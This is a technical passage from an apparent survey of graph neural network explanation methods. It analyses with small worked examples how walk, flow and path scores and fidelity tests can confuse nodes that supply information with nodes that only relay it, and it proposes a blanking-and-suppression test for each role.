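$$O\big(L\,(|V|+|E|)\,\mu(p)\big),$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of nodes and edges, $p$ is the largest number of units per node, and $\mu(p)$ is the time needed to multiply two matrices of that size. Earlier estimates for AMP-ave grew with $|V|^2$ because they allowed for every pair of nodes. A graph with 1,000 nodes and 4,000 edges has a million ordered pairs, but $|V|+|E|$ is only 5,000.

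The result doesn't cover networks with skip connections, such as the jumping knowledge network. In these networks, information can go straight from an early layer to the output, so a sequence with one node per layer doesn't describe every route.

The claim of exactness seems too strong even without skip connections. Suppose A has a feature of 5, D has −6, and both send their features to B, whose own feature is 0. In a linear network, B's state is −1. B reaches the target through X, which passes on the full amount, and through Y, which passes on half. The strongest positive walk is A → B → X → target, with a score of 5.

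The search by He and colleagues stores one continuation for B, which it chooses using B's whole state. It keeps Y because −0.5 through Y is larger than −1 through X. The best walk it can then return is A → B → Y → target, with a score of 2.5. AMP-ave makes the same mistake when it looks for the top walk, but *Relevant Walk Search* presents AMP-ave as an approximation. In ReLU networks, the problem can arise without any negative numbers, because X and Y may have different units active.

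The search can still work well in practice. On an artificial infection task, it recovered 99.07% of the correct paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave, and the two methods took almost the same time to run. The comparison used the equivalent of $\gamma=0$, the setting at which AMP-ave was known to be inaccurate.

### Cancelling walks and long lists

Walk scores can reveal cancellation that a removal test misses. When B's feature was −3 in the first A–B–C example, removing B had no effect, but its walks show that it supplied −6 and relayed 6. Pooling walk scores can hide the same kind of cancellation. If B relays 5 from A and −5 from D, its relay score is 0, the same as if it had relayed nothing. Reporting the positive and negative walks separately would avoid this, although a large $\gamma$ may already have shrunk the negative ones.

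Searches that return only positive walks leave out opposing evidence. *Relevant Walk Search* lists the 100 neuron-level walks with the largest absolute scores for each of two synthetic graphs. In one graph, the top 64 are all negative. In the other, the top 54 all score 0.1295, differing only in the eighth decimal place. A list of the ten strongest walks in that graph would leave out 44 that matter just as much.

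Even an accurate list of walks can give the wrong impression of a relay. In the earlier GCN where B has 100 neighbours and every feature is 1, B relays 0.50 of C's final state, spread over 100 walks of about 0.005 each. The strongest single walk stays at C and scores 0.25. The next, B → C → C, has B as its source and scores about 0.035. Someone who read only these two would conclude that B is a minor source, when it is mainly a relay and carries more of the output than any single walk.

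## Scoring message flows and cause-to-target paths

GNN-LRP needs access to the network's weights, and it misses gates. Another way to score routes is to remove messages or rewire the graph and measure how the output changes. FlowX does this for the same walks that GNN-LRP scores, and xPath does it for a node and one route from it to the target. Both give more information about the route than an edge mask does, but both can credit a pure relay with information that came from other nodes.

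### How FlowX samples message flows

*FlowX* calls each layer edge a message carrier. A message flow is a chain of carriers, one per layer, in which each carrier starts at the node where the previous one ended. *FlowX* treats the flows as players in a cooperative game and estimates a Shapley value for each.

A flow usually can't be removed by itself, because it shares its layer edges with other flows. FlowX therefore removes all the layer edges one by one in a random order, running the network after each removal. It splits each change in the output evenly among the flows that used the removed edge and were still intact before its removal. FlowX repeats the procedure with new random orders, 50 times in the experiments, and averages the results.

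The even split matters for telling sources from relays. Take the two-layer plain-sum network on A–B–C, with features of 5, 0 and 1 and C as the target, so that B is a pure relay and the output is 7. The table compares each flow's true value with its average score over all possible orders, counting only flows that end at C. (These scores follow from the sampling rule and leave out the learning step described below.)

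| Flow | True value | Average sampled score |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 5 | 3.88 |
| B → B → C | 0 | 0.75 |
| C → B → C | 1 | 1.38 |
| B → C → C | 0 | 0.17 |
| C → C → C | 1 | 0.83 |

If the layer edge A → B is removed first, the output falls by 5 and the flow from A gets all 5. But if B → C in the second layer is removed first, the output falls by 6 and the three flows through it get 2 each, including B → B → C, which carried nothing.

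Adding up the scores by first node gives B a source score of 0.92, although its record is 0. Its relay score is 5.25 instead of 6. More sampling wouldn't correct these scores, because the table already averages over every order.

Removing messages can reveal a blocking effect that propagating relevance misses. In the earlier ReLU example, B's −7 blocked everything and GNN-LRP gave every walk a score of 0. FlowX's sampling rule gives an average of 1.5 to A → B → C and −2 to B → B → C, because in some orders B's message to itself is removed first, which lets A's information through. These scores show that B suppressed the output, but they understate the effect, since blanking B raises the output by 7.

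### Learning the scores, and what the edges lose

The sampled values are a first estimate. FlowX then learns weights that turn the changes recorded during sampling into a final score for each flow. The training can aim for a necessary explanation, whose removal changes the prediction, or a sufficient one, which preserves the prediction when everything else is removed.

The network has no separate switch for each flow, so FlowX converts the flow scores into layer-edge scores, which can serve as a mask. The score of a layer edge is the sum over all the flows $F$ that use it:

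$$s(u,v,l)=\sum_{F\ni(u,v,l)}s(F).$$

This sum discards the information that made flows worth scoring. In the earlier pair of networks, the first sent A's record through X and B's through Y, and the second swapped them. Their true flow scores differ, but the layer-edge scores converted from them are identical. *FlowX* itself uses a synthetic dataset, BA-Traffic, to show that edge scores can lose information that flow scores contain.

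Training can't recover the routes through such a mask either. In the first network, giving a score of 4 to each of the two real routes produces the same mask as giving 4 to each of the two swapped ones. Only the sampled values contain evidence about which is right. Averaged over all orders, the sampling rule gives 2.6 to each real route and 1.4 to each swapped one, although the swapped routes carried nothing. The ranking is correct, but someone reading the scores would conclude that B sent part of A's record through Y.

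*FlowX* reports results on nine datasets and presents fidelity as curves rather than single numbers. Any comparison with a method that selects edges has to use the converted scores, so a good result supports FlowX's choice of edges but provides little evidence about its routes.

Sampling accounts for most of the computation. A graph with 100 directed edges has 300 layer edges in a three-layer network, so removing them all one by one in each of 50 rounds takes 15,000 runs of the network for one explanation. The basic version of GNN-LRP needs one backward pass per walk, so which method needs less computation depends on the number of walks.

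### FSX and its single score per node

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this computation in *FSX* by using the network's internal messages to choose a small subgraph and then dividing credit among the nodes inside it. Their "message flow" is a single layer edge $(u,v,l)$, not a whole walk, so FSX starts with less information about routes than FlowX does.

For each layer edge, FSX multiplies the sender's state by a damping factor between 0 and 1, but only in the message to that one receiver in that one layer. The sensitivity of the layer edge is the size of the resulting change in the score for the predicted class:

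$$S(u,v,l)=\big|s_{\text{orig}}-s_{\text{pert}}^{(u,v,l)}\big|.$$

Feng and colleagues say this stage simulates node perturbations in a single forward pass, but their algorithm runs a modified copy of the network for every layer edge, or 300 runs for the graph above. With a damping factor of 0, the calculation is the same as removing each layer edge in turn, except that taking the absolute value hides whether a message supported or opposed the prediction.

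FSX keeps the most sensitive 20% of the layer edges. It projects them onto the input graph by collecting every edge and node that appears in the selection in any layer. The weight $w(u,v)$ of each edge is the sum of its sensitivities over the layers where it was selected.

The nodes of this subgraph then become players in a cooperative game. The value of a group $T$ is

$$\nu(T)=g\big(I(T)\big)\,f(G[T]),$$

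where $f(G[T])$ is the network's score for the class when it sees only the nodes in $T$ and the edges among them, and $I(T)$ is the total weight of those edges. The function $g$ is a sigmoid, so a group that includes more of the sensitive edges has its score multiplied by a number closer to 1.

FSX draws 100 random orders in which the nodes could join and averages the change in value that each node brings. It weights this average by $g$, so changes count for more when the resulting group contains many sensitive edges. FSX outputs one number per node. This number combines credit for the node's features and for sustaining the critical messages, because both go into the same value function, and FSX doesn't report them separately.

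The A–B–C network shows how much information the merger hides. With features of 5, 0 and 1 and a damping factor of 0, the first-layer sensitivities are 5 for A → B, 1 for C → B and 0 for B → C. We can see B's role because the sensitivity of B → C rises to 6 in the second layer.

Suppose FSX keeps the two most sensitive layer edges. The projected subgraph contains A, B and C, with weights of 5 on A → B and 6 on B → C, and no longer records which layer each came from. If C is always present, the network's output is 1 without B, 2 with B alone and 7 with both A and B. Setting the midpoint of the sigmoid to 3, the median of the four possible edge totals, and its temperature also to 3 gives A a score of 3.9 and B a score of 4.0. A supplied 5 of the output and B supplied none of it, but their scores are almost equal. (Feng and colleagues specify the median as the usual midpoint. The temperature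 is a choice made for this example.)

Feng and colleagues tested FSX on a three-layer GIN with two molecule datasets, BBBP and ClinTox, and two sentence datasets, Graph-SST2 and Graph-Twitter. They compared it with FlowX, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphEXT, which scores nodes with a variant of the Shapley value. They report that FSX had the best fidelity when its chosen nodes were removed, did better than the others on most datasets when only those nodes were kept, and took substantially less time per explanation. They give these results only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

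The lower running time is plausible. For a subgraph of 15 nodes, 100 sampled orders take about 1,500 runs, each on a small graph. With the 300 runs of the first stage, the total is about 1,800, or about an eighth of the 15,000 runs that FlowX's sampling takes in the same example. The reduction is smaller if the selected layer edges are spread over most of the graph.

The fidelity results are harder to interpret because Feng and colleagues describe removing a node in one place as masking its features and in another as taking it out of the graph. The two are very different for a relay. Masking a pure relay's features changes nothing in a linear network, so under that version of the test, an explanation would lose fidelity by including the relays that FSX's game rewards.

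### A cause and a path

xPath changes what counts as an explanation. Li, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fine-Grained Explainability for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, designed it for heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node or edge. An xPath explanation is a pair $(v,P)$, where $v$ is a node that the method calls the cause and $P$ is a simple path from $v$ to the target.

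Their example is a graph of authors, papers and conferences. A network classifies author $a_1$ as an AI researcher, and an ordinary explanation marks another author, $a_2$, as important. The graph has two simple paths from $a_2$ to $a_1$. On one, both authors have written papers with a third author, $a_3$. On the other, both have published at the same conference. Influence along the first path would suggest that the model relied on collaborators, and influence along the second that it relied on shared venues. Deleting $a_2$ would remove its influence along both paths, so an investigator couldn't learn from the deletion which one the model used.

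To score a single path, xPath has to block the walks that follow it and leave the others alone. A walk may go back and forth, while a simple path may not, so many walks can belong to one path. Li and colleagues say that a walk belongs to $(v,P)$ if it ends with a stretch that meets these conditions:

- The stretch starts at $v$ and reaches the target only at its last step.
- Every step either stays at the same node or uses an edge of $P$, in either direction.
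- Erasing the loops leaves exactly $P$.

For the path D → C → B → A, the walk D → C → B → C → B → A qualifies because it only repeats part of the path, but D → C → A does not because it skips B.

### Blocking one path by adding proxy nodes

xPath builds a new graph in which D's information can still leave through C but can't complete the path, whereas deleting the edge D → C would block both of those walks.

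It first makes a proxy of each node between the two ends, here B′ and C′, with the same features and type as the original. It then replaces the edge D → C with D → C′. Information can pass between C′ and B′ in both directions, but B′ has no edge to A, so walks that follow the path cannot complete it. The proxies keep edges that leave the path, so C′ has an edge to A and the shortcut remains as D → C′ → A. Walks that never use D → C can still take the original nodes.

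Li and colleagues state a theorem that the rewired graph blocks all the walks belonging to the path and keeps an equivalent of every other walk. Equivalent walks have the same features and the same types of nodes and edges, but they may have different weights, because a network with attention or averaging recomputes its coefficients on the rewired graph. Rewiring is structural deletion with extra nodes and has the same side effects, which matter here because both architectures in their experiments use attention.

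The influence score compares the predictions on the two graphs. If $y$ is the original class, $y'$ the class after rewiring and $p$ and $p'$ the two probabilities of class $y$, then

$$\mathrm{IF}(v,P)=\begin{cases}1+(p-p') & \text{if } y'\neq y\\ -1+(p-p') & \text{if } y'=y.\end{cases}$$

If blocking a path changes the predicted class, the path scores between 0 and 2. Otherwise, it scores between −2 and 0. A score below −1 means blocking the path made the original class more likely, and Li and colleagues discard such explanations as invalid. This rule removes evidence against the predicted class, as the positive-only searches for walks did.

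### When the relay outranks the source

For a walk to belong to a path, only its last stretch has to start at the cause. The walk itself can start anywhere, so xPath also blocks information that merely passes through the cause on its way to the target.

We can test this on A–B–C with features of 5, 0 and 1. The network again takes plain sums over two layers, and the output at C is 7. This is our calculation from the paper's definitions, not an experiment by Li and colleagues. We measure influence as the drop in the output because the example has no classes.

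| Cause and path | Walks with nonzero value that xPath blocks | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|
| B, by B → C | A → B → C (5) and C → B → C (1) | 6 |
| A, by A → B → C | A → B → C (5) | 5 |

The rewiring gives the same results. The path B → C has no nodes between its ends, so xPath only deletes that edge, and the output falls from 7 to 1. For A → B → C, xPath deletes A → B and sends A's information to a proxy of B that has no outgoing edges, and the output falls to 2.

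xPath would therefore name B as the main cause of C's result and A as the second, although B has no record and A supplied most of the output. In a two-class model whose probability rises with the output, the influence score would rank them in the same order. An investigator who took "cause" to mean a node whose own data mattered would open a file on the wrong account.

If B's feature is 2, the definition gives B a score of 8, but deleting B → C lowers the output by 10. The difference comes from the walk B → C → C, in which C keeps what it received for another layer. The definition leaves this walk out because it reaches the target before its last step, but deleting B → C blocks it too. The theorem therefore doesn't hold as stated when the target has a self-loop.

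The ranking also depends on the network's coefficients. If the network takes means instead of sums, blocking B → C lowers the output by only 0.25, as deleting B did earlier, while blocking A → B → C lowers it by 0.75. A then outranks B, but only because the deletion hides most of what B relays.

In a plain-sum network, we can separate what the cause supplies from what it relays by scoring a path, blanking the cause's features, and scoring the path again. If B's feature is 2, the rewiring score falls from 10 to 6, so B supplied 4 and relayed 6. If B's feature is already 0, the score stays at 6, so B only relays. This extra step needs only two more runs of the network and no access to its weights, so it suits xPath, which treats the model as a black box.

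### Searching outward from the target

The number of simple paths can grow exponentially with the number of edges, so xPath doesn't score them all. It builds paths outward from the target. At each step, it extends every newly kept path by one edge in up to $m$ random ways, scores the results and keeps the best $b$ paths found so far. It stops after as many steps as the network has layers, or when it can't improve the list. Most of the experiments used $b = 2$ and $m = 10$, so xPath computed at most 60 scores for a three-layer network.

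Counting information that passes through the cause helps this search. If the score for B → C measured only what B supplied, a pure relay would score zero, and the search could drop it before trying A → B → C. The search can still miss a source when contributions cancel. If B's feature is −3, blocking B → C leaves the output at 1, so in a larger graph other paths could outrank B → C. The search would then never find the path from A, which carries 5.

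Li and colleagues tested xPath on ACM and DBLP, two academic networks, and IMDB, a network of films, directors and actors. The models were a two-layer HGT and SimpleHGN with two or three layers. To measure fidelity, they kept only about five nodes from each explanation and measured the percentage of predictions that changed class, so lower is better. The table gives this percentage and the total time to explain all the test nodes. Attention is a simple baseline that multiplies the attention weights along each path and adds up the results.

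| Dataset and model | xPath | SubgraphX | Attention | xPath time | SubgraphX time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, three-layer SimpleHGN | 4.1% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 0.6 h | 13.5 h |
| DBLP, three-layer SimpleHGN | 0.3% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 1.2 h | 27.9 h |
| IMDB, three-layer SimpleHGN | 2.5% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 0.1 h | 9.0 h |
| ACM, HGT | 5.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 h | 3.9 h |

xPath had the lowest rate of changed predictions in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model. With 1,000 test nodes, its longest total time comes to about four seconds per explanation.

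The exception, ACM, is relevant to relays because paths that linked two papers through a subject node filled the top places. Subject nodes in ACM have many more connections than author nodes. The explanations that failed contained no author nodes. When Li and colleagues replaced the last path in each explanation with the best path they had found through an author node, the failure rate fell from 5.5% to 0.0%. A list of the strongest paths can therefore repeat one kind of connection and leave out another that the prediction also depends on.

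As Li and colleagues point out, this fidelity test isn't really suited to xPath. The test merges the selected paths into one subgraph and deletes everything else, whereas an influence score describes the effect of removing the walks along one path from an otherwise complete graph. The test also cannot penalise xPath for ranking B above A, because a subgraph that includes the path A → B → C includes both nodes.

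### What the path shows and what "cause" can hide

In one case study, a three-layer SimpleHGN classified a paper in the ACM dataset, and xPath found two paths to it from the same second paper. The path through a shared author scored 1.04, and the path through a shared subject scored −1.00. Blocking the author path changed the predicted topic, while blocking the subject path made practically no difference. A single score for the second paper could not have shown that the two paths had different effects. However, blocking the author path lowered the original topic's probability by only 0.04, so the model was close to undecided.

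The other case study, which explains a prediction of an author's research area in DBLP, is less clear. xPath named a conference as one cause, with a path through a paper the author had published there. Li and colleagues conclude that the model made its prediction partly because of that publication. This reasonably describes the route, but the explanation doesn't show whether the conference is a source, a relay for the papers around it, or both. Other papers from the same conference lie three hops from the author, within reach of the three-layer model, and their information would also pass through the conference. xPath counts all of it towards the conference's score.

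### Paths between the two ends of a predicted link

Recommendation systems often predict a missing link, such as one between a user and an item. *PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains such a prediction with paths that join the two nodes. It calls these nodes the source and the target, but "source" here means only one end of the link, whether or not that node's features influence the prediction.

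PaGE-Link first prunes nodes with few connections and then learns an edge mask, much as GNNExplainer does. An extra term in the objective raises the mask values of edges on good paths and lowers the rest. The score of a path $p$ adds up one term per edge:

$$\mathrm{Score}(p)=\sum_{e=(u,v)\in p}\big[\log\sigma(M_e)-\log D_v\big],$$

where $\sigma(M_e)$ is the edge's mask value and $D_v$ is the degree of the node it leads to. A standard shortest-path algorithm can find the best paths because the score is a sum.

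The second term penalises well-connected intermediaries. Zhang and colleagues argue that a customer learns little from an explanation that links vanilla ice cream to "grocery", while a link to "vanilla" is informative. That is a sensible way to choose explanations for customers, but it isn't evidence about the model. If "grocery" has 1,000 connections and "vanilla" has 10, the edge into "vanilla" could have a mask value 100 times smaller and still score as well. The explanation could therefore leave out a node that relayed most of the information because it has many connections.

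On two datasets with known answers, PaGE-Link's masks identified the correct edges with AUCs of 0.928 and 0.954, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An adapted GNNExplainer scored 0.829 and 0.608. However, Zhang and colleagues created the links to be predicted by joining nodes already connected by a short path that avoided high-degree nodes, and they counted those paths as the correct explanations. The test therefore favours a method that looks for such paths.

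The PaGE-Link evaluation also included a survey in which people with and without a background in GNNs chose the best explanation for 100 recommendations. They chose PaGE-Link's explanation in 78.79% of 340 responses. This supports the claim that people prefer connected paths, which SubgraphX's evidence didn't establish. However, the respondents couldn't check which explanation matched the model.

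The roles along such a path also differ from those in xPath. The network calculates a state for each end separately and then compares the two, so no information has to travel from one end to the other. If a user bought an item with the attribute "vanilla" and the recommended item has it too, two layers are enough for information from the attribute to reach both ends. The attribute, in the middle of the path, may then be the source of the influence, but the path doesn't show whether it is.

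### Collapsing the intermediaries

*HiSE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions on heterogeneous graphs by scoring features rather than individual routes. It divides the graph by meta-path, a pattern of node types such as paper–author–paper. For each meta-path, it joins every pair of papers that the pattern connects, producing a graph of papers only. The author nodes in between become part of the edges and can't receive a score.

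HiSE then fits a sparse linear model to the network's predictions for the papers near the target. The coefficients indicate which features matter under that meta-path. To combine the meta-paths, HiSE gives more weight to those whose single-pattern graphs yield predictions closer to the network's predictions on the full graph.

The method is fast, taking between 0.10 and 3.77 seconds per node in tests on four architectures and two datasets. It usually had the best fidelity of the eight methods compared. For an HGT on ACM, classifiers retrained on the ten features the method chose agreed with the original model 86% of the time, against 78% for the next best method. Like the earlier retraining experiments, this result is evidence about the features, not about how the original model used them.

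HiSE's meta-path weights can suggest that shared authors matter more to the model than shared magazines. But HiSE calculates these weights from the predictions for all papers, so every paper gets the same weights. In the example of the two authors, xPath could separate the route through $a_3$ from the route through the conference for that one prediction. HiSE would report how much each type of route matters across the dataset, without identifying $a_3$ or the conference.

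## Testing whether an explanation tells the roles apart

xPath can name a pure relay as the main cause of a prediction without losing marks for fidelity. The usual tests of an explanation check which nodes and edges it contains, so they can't check whether it gives those nodes the right roles.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Most fidelity tests ask one of two questions about an explanation $R$ of a graph $G$. Necessity is about how much the prediction changes without the explanation, and sufficiency is about how well the explanation preserves the prediction by itself. If $p(\hat y\mid G)$ is the probability of the originally predicted class, the most common versions are

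$$\mathrm{Fid}^+=\big|p(\hat y\mid G)-p(\hat y\mid G\setminus R)\big|,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-=\big|p(\hat y\mid G)-p(\hat y\mid R)\big|.$$

A good explanation should have a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) lists several variants, which differ mainly in how they change the graph. Fid− deletes the edges outside the explanation and sets the features there to zero, while a measure called unfaithfulness only sets the features to zero.

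We can apply both approaches to the two-layer plain-sum network on A–B–C, where the nodes have features 5, 0 and 1 respectively. A is the main source, B is a pure relay, and the output at the target, C, is 7. C always stays in the graph, and the table gives changes in the output instead of probabilities.

| Explanation | Change when we delete it | Change when we delete the rest | Change when we blank it | Change when we blank the rest |
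|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A and B | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When nodes are tested by deletion, the relay, B, scores higher than the source, A, on both measures. Removing B changes C's prediction more than removing A does, because B also relays C's own record back to C. Keeping only A cuts A's route to C, so a correct list of sources fails the sufficiency test. The explanation that scores best contains both nodes and marks them the same way.

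Blanking identifies A as the source, but it doesn't distinguish B from a node that played no part. Adding either one to an explanation that already contains A leaves both scores unchanged.

If an explanation also labelled A as the source and B as the relay, swapping the two labels would not change any number in the table, because the tests use only the set of nodes.

### The infection task

Comparing an explanation with a known answer avoids some of these problems. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) used the infection task mentioned earlier, in which the correct explanation is a path from an infected node to the target. Unless the infected node is next to the target, the path crosses healthy nodes, which act as relays.

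He and colleagues reran a version of it in 2025. They generated random directed graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, in which each node receives messages from about four others on average. They trained a four-layer network that sums its messages on four of these graphs to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node, with one class for each distance from 0 to 4 and another for longer distances. The network made no mistakes on a fifth graph.

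In this test, their own path search recovered 99.07% of the correct paths, and AMP-ave recovered 91.12%. They left out nodes in the last class, which have no path to find, and nodes with more than one correct path. In the example they show, AMP-ave departs from the correct path in the third layer.

This is good evidence that their search can find routes in this network. But the infected node is the source and the healthy nodes after it are relays, and the test scores a search on finding the whole path, regardless of what the search implies about each node. This matters less for walks, which have a direction and start at the source, than for edge masks, which Shin and colleagues compared with the same kind of path. A mask can cover the path perfectly without showing where the information came from. The reader would know the source only because the infected node is labeled as infected, and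 real data rarely has such labels.

Some of the paths contain no relay. By a rough calculation from the settings of the random graphs, about a third of the eligible targets would be infected themselves or next to an infected node. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* notes that the correct explanation for an infected node is the node itself. Easy cases like this may have raised the average scores in that study. Recovery rates for each distance would therefore be more informative than a single average.

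### When the known answer is wrong

A known answer is useful only if the network relies on it. Faber and colleagues warned about this, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their main concerns. A network trained to distinguish graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B could detect only B and let its bias terms produce the other class when B is absent. An explanation that omits motif A would then describe the network correctly but be marked wrong by the benchmark. The same can happen if the network is badly trained or its architecture steers it towards other parts of the graph. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations, also cautions that it isn't always clear whether a model used the ground truth.

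The infection task has a milder form of this problem. A distance of three is correct only if every node within two steps is healthy, because an infected node there would shorten the distance. The network therefore has to take into account that these nodes are healthy, but the path treated as the correct explanation leaves most of them out. A method that gave them credit would score lower, even though the prediction depended on them.

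Faber and colleagues also warned about trivial explanations, which match the known answer without using the network. In some benchmarks, marking a node's nearest neighbours can be enough to do this. In the infection task, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm would recover every path in He and colleagues' test, because the graph and the infected nodes are known. High recovery is therefore informative only for methods that have to work from the network's computations, as both searches did.

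*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that necessity and sufficiency scores correlated strongly with accuracy against known answers on three datasets. This is a reasonable argument for using such scores when no known answer exists. However, the known answers marked whole structures, such as a cycle of nodes, so a method could do well on both kinds of test without telling the nodes' roles apart.

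### Graphs the network has never seen

Deleting most of a graph can leave a graph unlike any in the training data. The prediction may then change because of this difference, even if the deleted part didn't matter. Keeping only the sources is an extreme case, since it can leave a few nodes with no edges between them.

Di Mauro and colleagues cite three attempts to deal with this. *GInX-Eval* (2023) retrains the network on graphs with edges removed. Robust Fidelity repeatedly removes random subsets of edges rather than everything at once, and F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network so that incomplete graphs are less unusual.

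These remedies make the scores easier to trust, but a retrained network may learn to use a different route, which would make a relay look dispensable even if the original network depended on it. *GInX-Eval* compares explanation methods with random scores, the known answer and the known answer reversed. This is a sensible test of whether a method ranks edges better than chance, though the known answer again marks all its edges the same way.

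Removing edges at random makes the result depend on distance. If each edge of an explanation is removed with probability 0.3, a source one edge away loses its route 30% of the time, and a source four edges away with a single route loses it 76% of the time. The more distant source could look more necessary only because its messages cross more edges.

### Metrics that disagree

Azzolin and colleagues prove that two measures of the same property can disagree as much as their scales allow, depending on the network and graph. In one of their experiments, the model LECI's explanations scored higher for sufficiency than GSAT's, 81 to 78, when the test could replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph. When the test only removed edges, GSAT's scored higher, 84 to 82. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they show why a fidelity score means little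 unless the reader knows how the test changed the graph.

Their second result is a bigger problem for anyone looking for relays. Suppose a one-layer network makes a prediction for the node at the end of a long row. Only that node and its neighbour can affect the result. An explanation that lists the neighbour and one that lists the entire row get the same Fid+, because deleting either cuts the target off from everything else. An explanation can therefore include nodes that neither supplied nor relayed anything without lowering its Fid+.

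Azzolin and colleagues propose removing a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead, so that irrelevant edges use up some of the removals. They tested this on GSAT by enlarging its explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. Their measure of necessity fell from 54 to 34, while the score from the version that removes each edge at random rose from 18 to 21. Fixing the number of removals is a clear improvement, but it only penalises irrelevant edges and does not test what the relevant ones did.

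They also show that asking for perfect faithfulness can be pointless. In an injective network, any change to the nodes within reach changes the result, so the only perfectly sufficient and necessary explanation of a node's prediction is that node's entire $L$-hop neighbourhood, whatever the network has learned. *BAGEL* similarly notes that the full input is also a faithful explanation.

In an injective network, changing the features of any node in that neighbourhood changes the result at least slightly, so no node there is a pure relay unless its features already equal the blank value. A useful test therefore has to measure how much a node supplies and how much it relays, rather than whether either amount is exactly zero.

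### Explanations that only carry the answer

Self-explainable GNNs produce their own explanations. An extractor selects a small subgraph, and a classifier makes its prediction from that subgraph, so it seems that the subgraph must contain the reasons for the prediction.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that a network can always predict the right class while its explanations leave out every node that determines the class. In their RBGV dataset, each graph has red and blue nodes, and its class depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the class. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then select the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn which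 class goes with green and which with violet.

The selected node acts much like a relay. It carries the result of the count to the classifier, although it has nothing to do with the class and passed on no messages from the red and blue nodes. The explanation marks this node and leaves out the red and blue nodes that the count came from.

The researchers trained three kinds of self-explainable network to do this deliberately, with little or no loss of accuracy. They then measured how often each metric rejected the resulting explanations. A correct metric would reject all of them. The ranges cover the three kinds of network, with up to 50 altered graphs per explanation.

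| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Random edge removal outside the explanation | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| Images of digits | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21–70% | 4–5% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 8–51% | 9–44% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

EST, the extension sufficiency test, is their own proposal. It starts with the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph, and records the largest change in the prediction:

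$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big).$$

Here $f$ is the complete network and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. Trying many combinations makes a misleading explanation less likely to pass the test, but it also raises the chance that an unfamiliar graph will change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept that EST may reject some faithful explanations for this reason.

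The problem can arise without any manipulation. A network called SMGNN, trained normally on RBGV, reached 98.9% accuracy and produced explanations made of green and violet nodes. EST rejected 87% of these explanations on average. Fid− rejected 54%, but that figure varied greatly between training runs. EST rejected only 2% of GSAT's explanations of digit images, which mostly picked out the digits, so it doesn't reject everything. It also rejected none of GSAT's explanations of sentences, but those marked the whole graph.

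EST checks for missing sources better than the older metrics do, but it doesn't separate sources from relays. In the A–B–C example, an explanation containing A and C gives an output of 1, and adding B raises it to 7. EST would penalise the explanation by 6, even though it lists the sources correctly. If the explanation contains all three nodes, the penalty is 0, no matter which of them is marked as the source.

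### A test for each role

Blanking a node's features and then suppressing its messages, which separated the two contributions earlier, also gives a more direct test of an explanation. For each node that the explanation marks:

1. Change the node's features to a blank value and keep the graph intact.
2. Keep those features blank and suppress every message the node sends to other nodes, in every layer, without recalculating the coefficients.

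If the coefficients are fixed and the blank value is 0, a linear network's output falls by the node's source contribution at step 1 and by its relay contribution at step 2. For gates, it helps to repeat step 1 with every other node's features blank as well. The table applies these steps to the earlier examples. A negative drop means the output rose.

| Node | Drop at step 1 | Further drop at step 2 | Drop at step 1 with all other nodes blank |
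|---|---|---|---|
| A, a source with feature 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B, a pure relay with feature 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B, a source and relay with feature 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B, an opposing source and relay with feature −3 | −6 | 6 | −6 |
| B, a gate in the ReLU network with feature −7 | −7 | 6 | 0 |
| Q, a gate in the attention network | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If an explanation labels B a pure relay, step 1 should change almost nothing and step 2 should change the output. If it labels A a source, step 1 should change the output. Unlike fidelity, this test gives a different result when we swap the source and relay labels.

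The first two columns don't distinguish gates from sources. Q looks like an ordinary source, and the gate with a feature of −7 looks like a source of opposing evidence. The last column separates them, because a source in a linear network has the same effect whatever the other nodes contain, while a gate has less to block or let through when the other nodes are blank. (For Q, this assumes that blanking P doesn't change the attention weights.) The comparison isn't conclusive, because two sources that matter only in combination would also produce different numbers in the first and last columns.

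In an attention network, we can run a more specific check by blanking Q twice, first with the attention weights from the original run and then with weights the network recomputes. The difference between the two drops is Q's effect on P's message.

### What could mislead the test

Redundancy can hide either role, as it did with the two interchangeable relays in the network that takes maximums. Blocking all the claimed relays together would show that the prediction depends on at least one of them. Sources that duplicate each other also need to be tested together at step 1.

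The test suppresses messages instead of deleting node B because, in a network that takes means, deletion would make the network average over the remaining neighbours, which could make B look as if it relayed nothing. An attention network also needs a run with the attention weights fixed at their original values, since suppression can change the weights in later layers.

A blank value other than 0 can also cause mistakes, because step 2 then removes whatever the blank features were sending along with what the node relayed. If a relay carries contributions that cancel each other out, step 2 will show no drop unless we blank one of the senders first.

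The same approach can link a source to a relay. Blocking B lowers the output by 6 when A's features are intact and by 1 when they are blank. B therefore relayed 5 from A, and the other 1 came from C.

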